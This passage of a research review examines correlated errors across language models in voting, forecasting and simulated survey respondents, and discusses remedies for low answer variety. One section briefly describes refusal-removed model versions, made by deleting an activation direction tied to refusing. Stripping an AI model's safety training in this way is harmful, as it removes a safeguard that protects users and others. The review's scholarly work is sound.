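Denisov-Blanch and colleagues directly tested voting among models from different companies. They used five tuned models from Google's Gemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen families. Each model answered every yes/no question 25 times at each of two temperatures, which gave 125 votes per question at a temperature of 1. The questions covered general facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events.

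The researchers tried five pooling rules: taking a majority vote, taking the most confident answer, weighting votes by confidence, weighting votes by how popular each answer was predicted to be, and choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, which gets more votes than the voters predicted. No rule reliably beat a single answer across the four sets of questions.

The test was too small to rule out a modest gain. Three of the sets had 100 questions each, and the expert set had 35. On the factual questions, for example, a vote among GPT-OSS-20B's own samples was right 80% of the time, compared with 74% for its single answers, but the margin of error on the vote was about eight points.

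The common-sense results are also odd, because GPT-OSS-20B's single answers were right 62.5% of the time but its majority answers were right only 38.9% of the time. Even if every correct majority had been unanimous, the correct answer would have needed an average of 39% of the votes on questions where the majority answer was wrong. Many votes would then have been fairly close, and a change in temperature should often have changed the most common answer, but it did so in only 1.5% of cases on this set. The two accuracy figures may therefore come from different sets of answers.

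Single answers about future events were right 49% to 53% of the time. If each voter has a 50% chance of being right, the group does too, even if the voters' errors are independent. So pooling's failure on these questions shows that the models had too little information to predict the events, not that they shared errors.

Math problems provide clearer evidence of shared errors than multiple-choice tests do, because a wrong answer can be almost any number or expression. On 53% of the MATH benchmark problems that several models got wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer.

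The random-string test shows that models can agree without any shared facts to draw on, but a simple habit might explain the agreement, such as choosing A, B, C or D when that letter appears in the string. Such a habit could come from pretraining or from tuning, and an experiment without base models can't show which.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models without internet access. Accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring highest. A vote among all 15 models scored 84.3%, or about 19 fewer correct answers than the best model.

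A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model in the group, even when the models' errors are independent. If one model is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 87% of the time. But this effect fades in a large group. With fifteen models that were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right 98% of the time. The legal models must therefore have missed many of the same questions, either because they shared gaps in knowledge or because those questions were harder for any model.

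### Whether tuning makes models alike

None of these results shows whether tuning made the models more alike. A good test would compare the wrong answers shared among base models from several developers with those shared among their tuned versions, on questions of similar difficulty. Nobody seems to have published one. The closest is the small comparison by Goel and colleagues, in which pairs of tuned models overlapped more than pairs of base models.

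That result is hard to interpret because of how they usually measure similarity:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would give the same answer if each sampled from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is what that probability would be if each model gave the right option the same probability on every question, equal to its average, and split the rest evenly among the wrong options. Sharpening the models' probabilities can raise this score without creating new shared mistakes.

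Suppose two models favor the same option on every four-option question, and that option is right half the time. If each model gives its favorite a probability of 40% and the others 20% each, their similarity is 0.04. If tuning raises the favorite to 97% and leaves 1% for each of the others, their similarity rises to 0.91. The favorites haven't changed, so a large vote would have the same winners. Part of the gap in similarity between base and tuned pairs may therefore reflect the tuned models' greater confidence.

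Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that tuning mostly reveals preferences a base model already has. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics they planned to test. The tuned model still had a favorite image for four of the five topics, such as a river for time. Adding one example with the favorite image raised that image's share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. One example that compared time to a sandwich did not have this effect. They also got base models to converge on preferred answers through prompting alone.

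Pretraining and tuning could both make different models' answers more alike. Base models from different companies may learn the same favorite answers from similar text, and tuning may then make each model give its favorite more often. Tuning would then make the models look more alike, although their shared preferences came from pretraining.

However, metaphors have no wrong answers, and Fortier and colleagues did not compare mistakes across companies. Their conclusion that fine-tuning can amplify a favorite but not introduce one is also too strong, because five to seven copies of the sandwich example in a training set of about a thousand were enough to teach it to the model.

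### Forecast errors contain the outcome

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that they function as "a single oracle with noise". Three such models are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.18 independent ones by the effective-number formula, though Spiro gives about 1.3.

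The correlation doesn't justify that conclusion. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Suppose two people forecast events that each have a true probability of 50%. Their forecasts average 50%, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1. The outcome contributes a variance of 0.25 to both errors, and each person's noise adds 0.01. The errors therefore correlate at

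0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01) = 0.96,

although neither person has any bias and their noise is unrelated. Three such forecasters would count as 1.03 independent ones. Yet averaging them removes two-thirds of the only error that anyone could have avoided. The effective number correctly describes total squared error, which is mostly luck in this example, but it says little about shared bias.

The pooled forecast of Metaculus's human forecasters, which had a Brier score of 0.084 on these questions, allows a rough correction. Spiro's figures imply that the models' errors had an average variance of about 0.162 and an average covariance of about 0.125. If the human crowd's error was all luck, subtracting 0.084 from both the variance and the covariance leaves only the error that the models could have avoided. The correlation between the models' errors is then 0.041 / 0.078, or about 0.5.

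This estimate would be too low if the human crowd made avoidable mistakes that the models shared. It also includes shared errors caused by missing information, because the models answered without searching the web, while people could follow the news. The overlap is probably real, but some of it may disappear when models can search the web.

Spiro also compares the 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, citing a 2014 paper by Mannes and colleagues on selecting the best members of a crowd. Spiro did not measure the correlation among the people who answered these 568 questions, and it was almost certainly higher. If their forecasts had varied independently around the crowd's forecast with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors would have correlated at 0.084 / (0.084 + 0.04) = 0.68. A correlation of 0.3 would require a standard deviation of about 44 points, which is implausibly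 large. The claim that models' errors are three to five times as correlated as people's therefore compares models on these questions with people on different ones.

Shared outcomes may also explain why the models' errors in Spiro resembled those of human forecasts from before ChatGPT. When Spiro averaged the errors in each of five subject areas, the two patterns matched closely (r = 0.87). For example, both the models and the humans overestimated the chance of technology events by about 25 percentage points. Spiro infers that the models inherited human biases from their training text, which would support the view that common training causes shared mistakes.

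But if unusually few of the technology events happened, the average errors of humans and models in that area would rise together. Most of the questions behind the comparison were early ones. On later questions, the match between human and model errors disappeared (r = −0.28), as one would expect if it depended on particular outcomes. With only five subject areas, either correlation could also be due to chance.

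The right answer to a Fermi problem is a fixed quantity, so it doesn't depend on luck. In the study by Fortuna and Bertalanič, errors had a correlation of 0.59 between single answers from different models and 0.91 between two answers from the same model. By the effective-number formula, thirty answers with a correlation of 0.59 are worth 1.65 independent answers, while thirty answers from one model are worth 1.10. Mixing models therefore adds more than repeating one model, but much less than the same number of independent answers would.

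Averaging also didn't reduce the models' overall bias, because all 15 tended to overestimate. Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams that used only one of those models. However, none of the 4,928 mixed teams tested was significantly better than a team that used only the best model in the mix. All the models were tuned, so the study can't show whether their base versions shared the same errors.

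### When a weaker forecaster helps

The Fermi and legal results both show that a mixed pool can beat its average member and still lose to its best one. Suppose two forecasters have errors that average zero and correlate at r, and the weaker one's typical error is k times the stronger one's. The squared error of their plain average, relative to that of the stronger forecaster alone, is

(1 + k² + 2rk) / 4.

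The average beats the stronger forecaster only if this is below 1. The table shows how much worse the weaker forecaster can be before the average stops helping.

| Error correlation | Largest typical error of the weaker forecaster, relative to the stronger |
|---|---|
| 0 | 73% larger |
| 0.5 | 30% larger |
| 0.77 | 13% larger |
| 0.9 | 5% larger |

Unequal weights can rescue a mixture that a plain average would spoil. The best weight for the weaker forecaster is

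(1 − rk) / (1 + k² − 2rk).

If the weaker forecaster's typical error is 25% larger than the stronger's and their errors have a correlation of 0.7, a plain average has 8% more squared error than the stronger forecaster alone. Giving the weaker one a weight of 15% produces 2% less squared error than the stronger forecaster alone. If the correlation is greater than the stronger forecaster's typical error divided by the weaker's, the best weight for the weaker one is negative, so the combined forecast should move away from the weaker forecast.

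Aitchison and colleagues tested which mix of models forecasts best with a limit of five forecasts per question. They used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of GPT-OSS-120B they had trained further on forecasting questions. The test covered 113 events from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. The best combination was two forecasts from the further-trained GPT-OSS-120B and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok.

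Grok was only the third most accurate model on its own, but it was the hardest to replace. The best team without it scored about 1.7 points lower than the best team overall, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out Gemini or GPT-5 lowered the score by less than 0.1 points. The researchers attribute Grok's value to its disagreement with the other models. They measured disagreement by comparing forecasts directly, so that shared outcomes would not make the models look more similar.

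These differences may be partly luck. Aitchison and colleagues used the same 113 questions to pick the best of 101 teams and to score it, and they give no confidence intervals. They also drew only three forecasts per model, so they never tested a team made up of five forecasts from the best model.

The specially trained model suggests that post-training does not always make models more alike. Mixing GPT-5 and Gemini with the best weights gained at most about 0.6 points over the better model alone, while adding the trained model brought a gain of about 2.7 points. Its forecasts also differed more from Gemini's than GPT-5's or Kimi's did. But the test did not include the original GPT-OSS-120B, so some of that difference may have existed before the extra training.

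In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) weighted models' forecasts using past results. Without searching the web, fifteen models forecast 94 prediction-market questions that resolved after their training data ended. The plain average of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313. A logistic regression fitted to 160 earlier questions combined the same forecasts and scored 0.241, giving nine of the models negative weights.

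Douven found that the regression tended to give larger weights, positive or negative, to models whose errors differed more from the other models' errors (a rank correlation of 0.48). The size of a model's weight had almost no relation to the model's accuracy. Douven concludes that the regression improved the forecasts by using differences between models' errors.

More cautious forecasts could explain most of the improvement. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, which would account for 0.063 of the 0.072 improvement. The plain average did worse than this because the models were often confident and wrong. Douven found that a formula using only two models scored 0.243, nearly as good as the full regression. The formula applies a logistic function to Gemini Pro's forecast minus Claude Haiku's, so its answers stay between 27% and 73%. The correlation of 0.48 is also weak evidence, since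 it comes from only 15 models.

A larger study gives better evidence for learned weights. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, analyzed 70 forecasters from ForecastBench in 16 groups. The members of each group had answered more than 1,000 questions in common. The study tested whether two weaker forecasters combined could match the strongest one in their group. With weights fitted on separate data, at least one weaker pair did so in 11 groups, and the best pair came within 5% of the strongest forecaster's Brier score in all 16.

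A control experiment by Peng and colleagues suggests that correcting each forecaster's calibration separately can't generally explain these gains. But there were 1,121 weaker pairs, or about 70 per group, so some could have done well by luck. The results are stronger evidence that good pairs exist than that a user could identify them in advance. Adding more models did not consistently improve the forecasts.

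### Crowds of models against crowds of people

Schoenegger and colleagues reported an early success for crowds of different models in 2024. According to Douven, the median forecast of 12 models on 31 questions was statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from that of 925 human forecasters. With so few questions, though, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

The 15 models Douven tested did much worse against people. On 208 questions, the unweighted average of their forecasts had about twice the Brier score of the prediction market, even when Douven used market prices from no later than the newest model's training cutoff. The comparison still favored the market, because most of the models had older training data and none could search the web.

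Systems that gather current information do better, and Aitchison and colleagues report that the top ones are approaching the accuracy of skilled human forecasters. A system can get there without mixing models. The AIA Forecaster used one model for all ten of its forecasts per question, and its score was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters.

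## Simulated survey respondents

A simulated survey has to match a real one in its averages, its spread, the relations between answers and the differences between groups. A simulated sample can do well on one of these and badly on the rest.

Recent studies find that language models often get the direction of group differences right but the spread of answers wrong. In a simulated survey, unlike in voting, too little variation between answers is itself an error. It is less clear that preference tuning causes it.

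### An audit of 37 models

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, started with 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about workplace change, engagement and their own performance. They gave 37 models profiles of 100 of these employees, each listing 11 details such as age, education and role. Each model then completed the whole questionnaire as each of the 100 employees.

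The researchers trained a classifier to tell the models' questionnaires from real ones. Its median AUROC was 0.99, where 0.5 is chance, and the lowest for any model was 0.97. The classifier did no better than chance at telling real questionnaires from those generated by a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that copies how often people choose each answer and how strongly their answers correlate.

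A narrow spread was one sign that answers were simulated. For the median model, the standard deviation of the answers to a question was 0.55 times the human figure on the performance questions and 0.47 times on the engagement questions, which gives variance ratios of about 0.30 and 0.22. The models chose the middle of the scale too often and the ends too rarely, although they were instructed to use the full range.

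The models' answers to different questions were also too consistent with each other. Doing one's own tasks well is different from helping colleagues, so scores on scales that measure them shouldn't track each other too closely. By a standard test, a third of the pairs of scales were too closely related in the human data, compared with two-thirds in the simulated data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė hypothesize that this is due to "persona collapse", in which a model may reduce a detailed profile to a single trait, such as "hardworking", and answer every related question accordingly.

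This consistency inflates the results a researcher would publish. Among the real employees, those with better attitudes to change were more engaged, and the more engaged ones rated their performance higher. This indirect link between attitude and performance had a strength of 0.16 in people and a median of 0.42 in the models. The models also produced links that people don't show. The audit reports such links in four of seven test cases, but that count pools the answers of all the models, and in such a large sample even a tiny link can be statistically significant. The median for a single model, two of seven, is a fairer figure.

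The simulation reproduced group differences better. When the researchers changed only the role in a profile, the simulated answers moved by an average of 0.49 standard deviations of the human answers, close to the real difference of 0.46 between managers and others. Changing the gender moved them by 0.06, and the human data show no clear gender difference. But a researcher with only simulated answers would measure these gaps against the narrower simulated spread, which would probably make the gaps look too large.

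The best model scored 0.81 on overall similarity. A copula fitted to the other 163 employees' answers scored 0.82, and the real answers of the 100 people scored 0.89. The copula had the advantage of human answers to the same questions, which a researcher planning a new survey doesn't have. For someone who already has 163 completed questionnaires, though, the result gives little reason to add simulated ones.

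Averaging all 37 models' answers for each person gave a score of 0.56, lower than any individual model's score, because the average removed much of the variation between people. Using one model for all of a respondent's answers, and different models for different respondents, would avoid that problem.

### Answers that follow the persona too closely

A persona is the description of a person that a model receives before it answers. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) measured how strongly the persona determines the answers. The study took 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and described each one by country, nine facts about their circumstances and 21 personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as each person, one question at a time.

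The researchers used regression to estimate how much of the variance in answers the persona could predict, for both people and models. Every figure in the table is a share of the variance in human answers.

| Source of answers | Variance the persona predicts | Remaining variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

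Real people with the same description still disagree a great deal, and the models failed to reproduce most of that disagreement. They also exaggerated the differences between descriptions, producing 2.4 to 3.2 times as much persona-driven variance as people do. These errors partly cancel in the total variance, so Gemini's ratio of 0.87 is fairly close to 1 even though too much of its variation comes from differences between descriptions.

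Sharpening would produce this pattern, because it acts separately on each persona. For Gemini, the settings alone could also produce it, since Suchecki and Florès ran the model at a temperature of zero, where even a base model would give nearly the same answer every time. GPT-5-mini is more informative because it runs at a fixed temperature of 1. When it answered three times for each of 1,000 personas, the variation between runs was only 12% as large as the variation among people that their personas don't explain. Repeating the prompt therefore restores little of the missing variation among individuals.

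The models relied heavily on whichever detail was closest in meaning to the question. On personal responsibility for reducing climate change, the value "caring for nature and the environment" accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers and 25% in people's. Country was the best predictor of people's answers. The prompt may have encouraged this, since the personal values always came just before the question and the prompts were all in English.

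Answers to different questions were also more closely related in the simulated data than among people. Suchecki and Florès calculated an effective number of dimensions, which would be 15 if the answers to all 15 questions were unrelated and 1 if they all moved together. It was 9.7 for people and just over 5 for each model, so someone looking for distinct groups of opinions in the simulated data would find fewer than really exist.

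The simulated averages also differed from the human ones, by a mean of 0.44 human standard deviations for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini. They differed most on political interest. About a third of people said they were "quite interested" in politics, compared with 80% of Gemini's simulated respondents and 89% of GPT-5-mini's. One in five people said they were "not at all interested", but only one in a thousand simulated respondents did.

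The models' answers correlated at only 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the real person behind each persona. These low figures partly reflect how little the persona descriptions reveal. Even the regression's best prediction from the same details would reach a correlation of only about 0.44 (the square root of 0.192), because those details leave most of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

### What a best guess does to the spread

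A simulated sample can be too narrow for a reason that has nothing to do with tuning. The variance of human answers has two parts:

total variance = variance between the average answers of different personas + average variance within a persona.

Suppose a persona description explains 30% of the variance in people's answers, and the other 70% is variation among people who share that description. A predictor that always returns the average answer for the persona reproduces only the 30%, so its variance ratio is 0.30 and its standard deviation is 55% of the human one. This is true however the predictor was trained. Returning the average gets as close as possible to each person's answer, but it is the wrong way to imitate a sample. To reproduce the full variance, the predictor would have to draw each answer at random from the distribution of answers that people with that description give.

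*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares three open language models with a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees and involves no preference tuning. The data came from a survey of 1,206 people in Taiwan after the 2024 elections. The language models received each person's demographic details and answers to 28 questions, then predicted their answers to 14 others. The random forest made the same predictions after learning from other respondents.

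The standard deviation of the forest's predictions was 0.72 times that of the real answers, and the language models' ranged from 0.67 to 0.85 times. Ku and colleagues call these figures variance ratios, but the actual ratios of variances are roughly 0.52 for the forest and 0.45 to 0.72 for the language models. The forest predicted 58% of answers exactly, compared with 52% for the best language model and the 47% that always giving the most common answer to each question would get.

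Ku and colleagues conclude that narrowing is partly a consequence of predicting individuals from limited information. The random forest result supports that conclusion, but it doesn't rule out preference tuning as a cause, because a random forest returns its best guess by design. A language model can draw its answers at random, and its original training encourages it to match the whole distribution. If 30% of people with some description would say "yes" in the training text, a base model does best by giving "yes" a probability of 30%. So we still need to know why a tuned model would behave like the forest. Possible reasons include sharpening during tuning and a low sampling temperature.

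The results don't fit models that only return their best guess either. In the European study, perfect best guesses would have a variance ratio of about 0.19, but the models' ratios were 0.87 and 0.62. In Taiwan, two of the three language models were less accurate than the forest, but their predictions varied more. If they were returning their best guesses, lower accuracy should have made their predictions vary less. The Taiwanese prompts also included the overall distribution of answers in the population, which may have helped the models spread their predictions.

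### Why removing refusals is not a test of tuning

Ku and colleagues also tested versions of the three models modified to stop refusing requests. Developers make these versions by finding a direction in the model's internal activations that is associated with refusing, then removing it. The table gives approximate variance ratios, calculated from the published standard deviations, and the share of answers each version predicted exactly.

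| Model | Variance ratio, original | Variance ratio, no refusals | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, no refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.72 | 0.81 | 51.3% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.71 | 0.58 | 52.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.45 | 0.20 | 47.6% | 45.4% |

The spread grew in one model and shrank in the other two. Ku and colleagues infer that the effect of safety training on variety depends on the model. They may be right, but the experiment is only weak evidence about preference tuning, because removing refusals leaves nearly everything else from post-training in place, including any habit of giving the most typical answer. Models can also learn to refuse during supervised fine-tuning. The edit may also damage a model in other ways, as the six-point fall in gpt-oss's accuracy suggests.

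### Training a model to take one side

A more direct experiment is to train a model towards one point of view and measure what it loses. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) did this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* with 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or keep it flexible. Each question has two reasonable answers that reflect opposing values. The researchers trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to prefer one side, then tested them on new questions.

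They measured each model's *default*, the side it takes when the prompt doesn't ask for either, and its *steerability*, the share of questions on which it takes each side when told to. Simulated respondents depend on steerability, because a persona is an instruction to answer as someone else would.

Supervised fine-tuning soon made the trained side the default on almost every question. Steerability started high, but by the end of training Llama 3.1 could take both sides on almost none of the questions. DPO on GPT-4.1 mini had a similar effect that depended on the penalty strength β. Steerability stayed above 80% with β at 2 but fell below 25% with β at 0.05, which is within the range Slocum and colleagues call typical.

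Dierking and colleagues also tried RLHF with raters who disagreed. At a β of 0.001, the majority's side became the default on 93% of questions with a 75% majority, about the same as the 92% with unanimous raters. With a 55% majority, the figure was 70%. The RLHF formula predicts almost complete dominance in all three cases, but the reward models barely learned the 55% majority's preference, so training had little to amplify.

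The results were less clear when the RLHF models answered in their own words. An AI judge's rating of how well they took the requested side fell from 6.28 out of 7 to between 4.30 and 5.50. Longer training lowered the rating in this test, but weakening the penalty that kept the model close to its starting point did not lower it further. If anything, the rating fell more when the penalty was stronger.

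In a smaller experiment, Dierking and colleagues selected 719 political questions from Pew Research Center surveys, choosing those on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans disagree. They then fine-tuned a model on the answers of one group or the other. Steerability fell from 46% to 31% on questions held back from training. Even the 46% was poor, since choosing at random would score 25%. Before fine-tuning, the model already gave the liberal group's answer on 82% of questions.

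The loss was reversible. When Dierking and colleagues trained the fine-tuned models further on which answer matches which group, steerability on the political questions rose to 66%, while the default hardly changed. They suggest that models become hard to steer mainly because they stop recognizing which answer fits the other side. That explanation fits the everyday decisions, where recognition and steerability fell together, but not the political questions, where recognition rose from 13% to 33% during the one-sided training while steerability fell.

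These experiments show that post-training, including DPO and RLHF, can make a model worse at simulating other people. They don't show how much this has happened in ordinary chatbots, because the training was deliberately one-sided, while developers of commercial models combine many goals. Also, one of the starting models, GPT-4.1 mini, had already been tuned. Supervised fine-tuning did similar damage, so the problem isn't specific to learning from preferences.

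### What older comparisons add

Studies of released models give some support to the idea that tuning is responsible. Dierking and colleagues cite Sorensen and colleagues, who found that instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base versions across a broad range of tasks. Suchecki and Florès cite a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues in which RLHF made answers much less varied than supervised fine-tuning did. Suchecki and Florès say such findings make tuning a plausible cause of the narrow answers in their own study but don't establish it.

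The best-known early survey studies are harder to use as evidence about tuning. Santurkar and colleagues reported in 2023 that the opinions models express can differ systematically from those of human groups, and that some models tuned on human feedback lean left. These findings concern the center of the answers rather than their spread. Bisbee and colleagues tested ChatGPT personas in 2024 on questions from American election surveys. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that those personas' answers varied too little, and that in about 32% of cases an effect had the opposite sign from the human one. Testing ChatGPT alone can't show whether a base model would have done better.

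Simulated answers can also be too varied. *LLMs as survey respondents* (Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave 43 models questions from the American Community Survey. The models' answers were more evenly spread than people's, and the order of the options affected the answers. A model that picks options almost at random has high variance but misrepresents the population, so a wider spread of answers wouldn't by itself make a base model a better simulator.

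A cleaner test would give the same personas and questions, at the same temperature, to copies of one model saved before and after each training stage. It would measure the variance within and between personas separately, as Suchecki and Florès did. If preference tuning sharpens the answers, variance within personas should fall at that stage and variance between personas should rise. The Olmo 3 copies that Karouzos and colleagues used would make this test possible.

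### Fine-tuning on a small human sample

Researchers often run a small pilot before a full survey, and several groups have used pilot answers to fine-tune a model. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*, tried this with an experiment in which 929 American adults played robbers. Participants read an announcement about new security at two beaches and estimated the chance that the security protected the first beach, the second or both. They then chose which beach to rob or gave up.

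GPT-4.1, prompted with each participant's demographic details, gave only 19 different combinations of the three estimates across 929 simulated participants, while the human participants gave 340. Fine-tuning on the answers of about 30 people raised the number to 244 or 374, depending on how the researchers chose the 30. Random noise would also raise this count, but fine-tuning moved the distribution of estimates closer to the human one, reducing the gap on a standard measure by at least half.

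Fine-tuning also made the decisions more sensible. The original model almost always robbed the beach it had just rated most likely to be protected. People did this only 25% of the time, and models fine-tuned on data from a quarter of the participants in every version of the experiment did it 24% of the time.

The fine-tuned models still failed to reproduce the study's findings. The original analysis estimated 22 regression coefficients, 13 of them statistically significant. Of the two models trained on 30 people, one recovered five of the 13 with the right sign and the other recovered none. The best of the larger models, trained on roughly 115 people, recovered ten, but its simulated answers also showed three significant effects that the human data did not. Models trained on about twice as many people did worse, so its result may be partly luck.

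Choi and colleagues report better results on relations between answers. Their data came from 1,466 South Koreans who judged the accuracy of 36 true and false claims about COVID-19. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a pilot of 74 people and tested it on the rest. The best version used a small added classifier to choose directly among the response options instead of writing its answers as text.

This version came closest to matching how much people vary in their ability to tell true claims from false ones. It also got the direction right for 11 of 12 correlations between that ability and traits such as age or skepticism, although it made the correlations about 28% too strong on average. In a regression with all 12 traits, it got nine directions right.

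The gain from the human data was uneven. On an agreement score for the 12 correlations, where 1 is perfect, the version with the classifier scored 0.85. Asking a model about one claim at a time, with no human answers, scored 0.80. Ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model writes out its answers, scored 0.60. With just 12 correlations to compare, the gap between 0.85 and 0.80 is small. Choi and colleagues set an easier test than Wang and colleagues, because a coefficient can be close to the human one and still differ from it in whether it is statistically significant.

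A pilot can also correct a simulated average without fine-tuning. The method compares the model's answers for the pilot participants with their real answers, then adjusts the model's average for everyone else. Choi and colleagues applied it to four ways of prompting. The uncorrected average ratings of the false claims ranged from 1.77 to 2.06, and the corrected ones were all 2.11 or 2.12, compared with a true figure of 2.04. The close agreement among the corrected averages suggests that most of the information came from the 74 real people. The method corrects only averages, not the spread of answers or the relations between them.

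Because GPT-4.1 was already a tuned model, it is unclear whether fine-tuning on 30 examples restored variety that earlier tuning had suppressed or taught the model a pattern it never had. Either way, a small amount of human data can repair the spread of responses more easily than the relations that most studies set out to measure.

### Which uses survive

Simulated respondents work best when only a ranking or a rough comparison matters. Suchecki and Florès cite a 2025 study by Maier and colleagues, which covered 57 surveys about personal-care products with 9,300 human responses. The models wrote free-text reactions, which a program converted to ratings. The resulting product ranking matched the human one about 90% as well as repeated human surveys would match each other. Suchecki and Florès accept such exploratory uses, along with comparisons between broad groups.

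They also recommend simulated respondents for trying out a questionnaire. This is sensible mainly because mistakes at that stage do little harm, as real people will answer the final version. None of the studies above tested whether a model has trouble with the same confusing questions that people do, so a simulated pilot that reveals no problems doesn't guarantee good wording.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė consider the models good enough for predicting the direction of an effect before a real study. In their data, this worked very well for the difference between managers and others, which is large and familiar from earlier research. It is riskier for a new hypothesis, because the models also produced links that don't exist in people, and someone with only simulated data can't tell those from real ones.

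Simulated respondents are a poor guide to how many people to recruit. The number of people a study needs is proportional to the variance of their answers. With a variance ratio of 0.30, as on the Lithuanian performance questions, a researcher who needs 400 people would plan for 120 and could easily miss a real effect. Wang and colleagues warn of this and suggest that a model fine-tuned on pilot data would do better. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė prefer a copula, which is cheaper but also needs human answers.

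Filling in answers that real participants left out is more promising when most of their other answers are available. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl tested three models on two surveys about new kinds of vehicles, hiding between 20% and 80% of each person's answers. They compared the models with a simple program that picks the answer worded most like one the person has already given. The models usually did better than the program. But on the survey that was not public, and so probably not in their training data, they did no better when given only 20% of the answers.

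The evidence does not support using these models to stand in for particular individuals, to study differences among people with similar profiles or to replace a human sample in a statistical analysis. A more detailed persona doesn't solve this by itself. Suchecki and Florès point out that the added detail may make the answers more predictable without restoring the variation among people who fit the same description.

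## Ways to restore variety

A remedy helps someone who pools answers only if it improves the vote, the selected answer, the average forecast or the simulated survey. Making the answers more varied doesn't guarantee this, since random words are as varied as text can be. Most studies of remedies measure the variety and quality of the answers, so there is much less evidence about pooled results.

### Why a higher temperature spoils text first

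Raising the temperature is the simplest remedy, but it often fails, for reasons Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*. Softmax never gives a token zero probability, so even a good model leaves a little probability on each of the thousands of tokens that make no sense at a given point. A higher temperature raises all these small probabilities at once.

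Suppose an answer begins with one of two ideas, with probabilities of 99% and 1%, and then runs for 100 tokens. At each token, ten sensible options share 99.9% of the probability equally, and 50,000 senseless ones share the rest.

| Temperature | Samples with the rare idea | Samples free of nonsense | Samples with the rare idea and no nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 90% | 0.90% |
| 1.1 | 1.5% | 67% | 1.01% |
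| 1.2 | 2.1% | 27% | 0.58% |
| 1.5 | 4.5% | 1 in 7 million | practically none |

The rare idea has only one chance to appear, while nonsense has 100. A small rise in temperature therefore helps slightly, but a larger one makes usable samples of the rare idea scarcer than they were at the original temperature. Verine and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified language model. As the temperature rises, the share of good texts that the model covers typically grows to a peak, then falls below its starting level.

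Decoders can discard very unlikely tokens before each draw, which removes most of the nonsense. But a tuned model may favor one answer so strongly that no practical temperature restores the others. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee told OpenAI's GPT-4o to draw from a stated distribution and measured the gap between the scores of its top two options. On some tasks the gap exceeded 14, which means odds of more than a million to one. At a temperature of 2, the highest OpenAI allowed, the odds would still be about 1,100 to one. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17.

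A modest increase in temperature can still help best-of-n. In an experiment by Slocum and colleagues, a DPO model solved about 6 percentage points more of the hard grade-school math problems within 128 attempts at a higher temperature. But at a temperature of 1.2, the model did poorly in nearly every test. At 1.4, one of its two-sentence stories about a doctor broke down into fragments of computer code.

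Another option is to start each answer at a high temperature and lower it as the answer grows, as Yang (2026) does in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. This makes sense because there are usually more plausible ways to continue an answer near its beginning. In one of Yang's experiments, majority votes on a multiple-choice test were more accurate when the samples branched early than when they branched late. This supports early variety for voting, but it doesn't show that the method beats an ordinary vote among complete, separate samples.

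### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized Sampling changes the prompt, not the model. The user writes "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities" instead of asking for a single joke. The model might list one joke with a probability of 0.35, another with 0.25 and so on. A program then draws one joke at random according to those probabilities, as described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*.

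The method is based on raters' preference for familiar text. If tuning on their ratings has taught a model to give the most typical response, a request for one joke produces the most typical joke. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who developed the method, show Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all giving the same joke about coffee. But the typical response to a request for five jokes is a list of five different ones, so the same tendency produces variety.

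According to *Verbalized Sampling*, its method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did, and more capable models benefited more. The paper reports that factual accuracy stayed the same and safety did not decline. The main gains were in poems, stories, jokes, simulated dialogue and open-ended questions.

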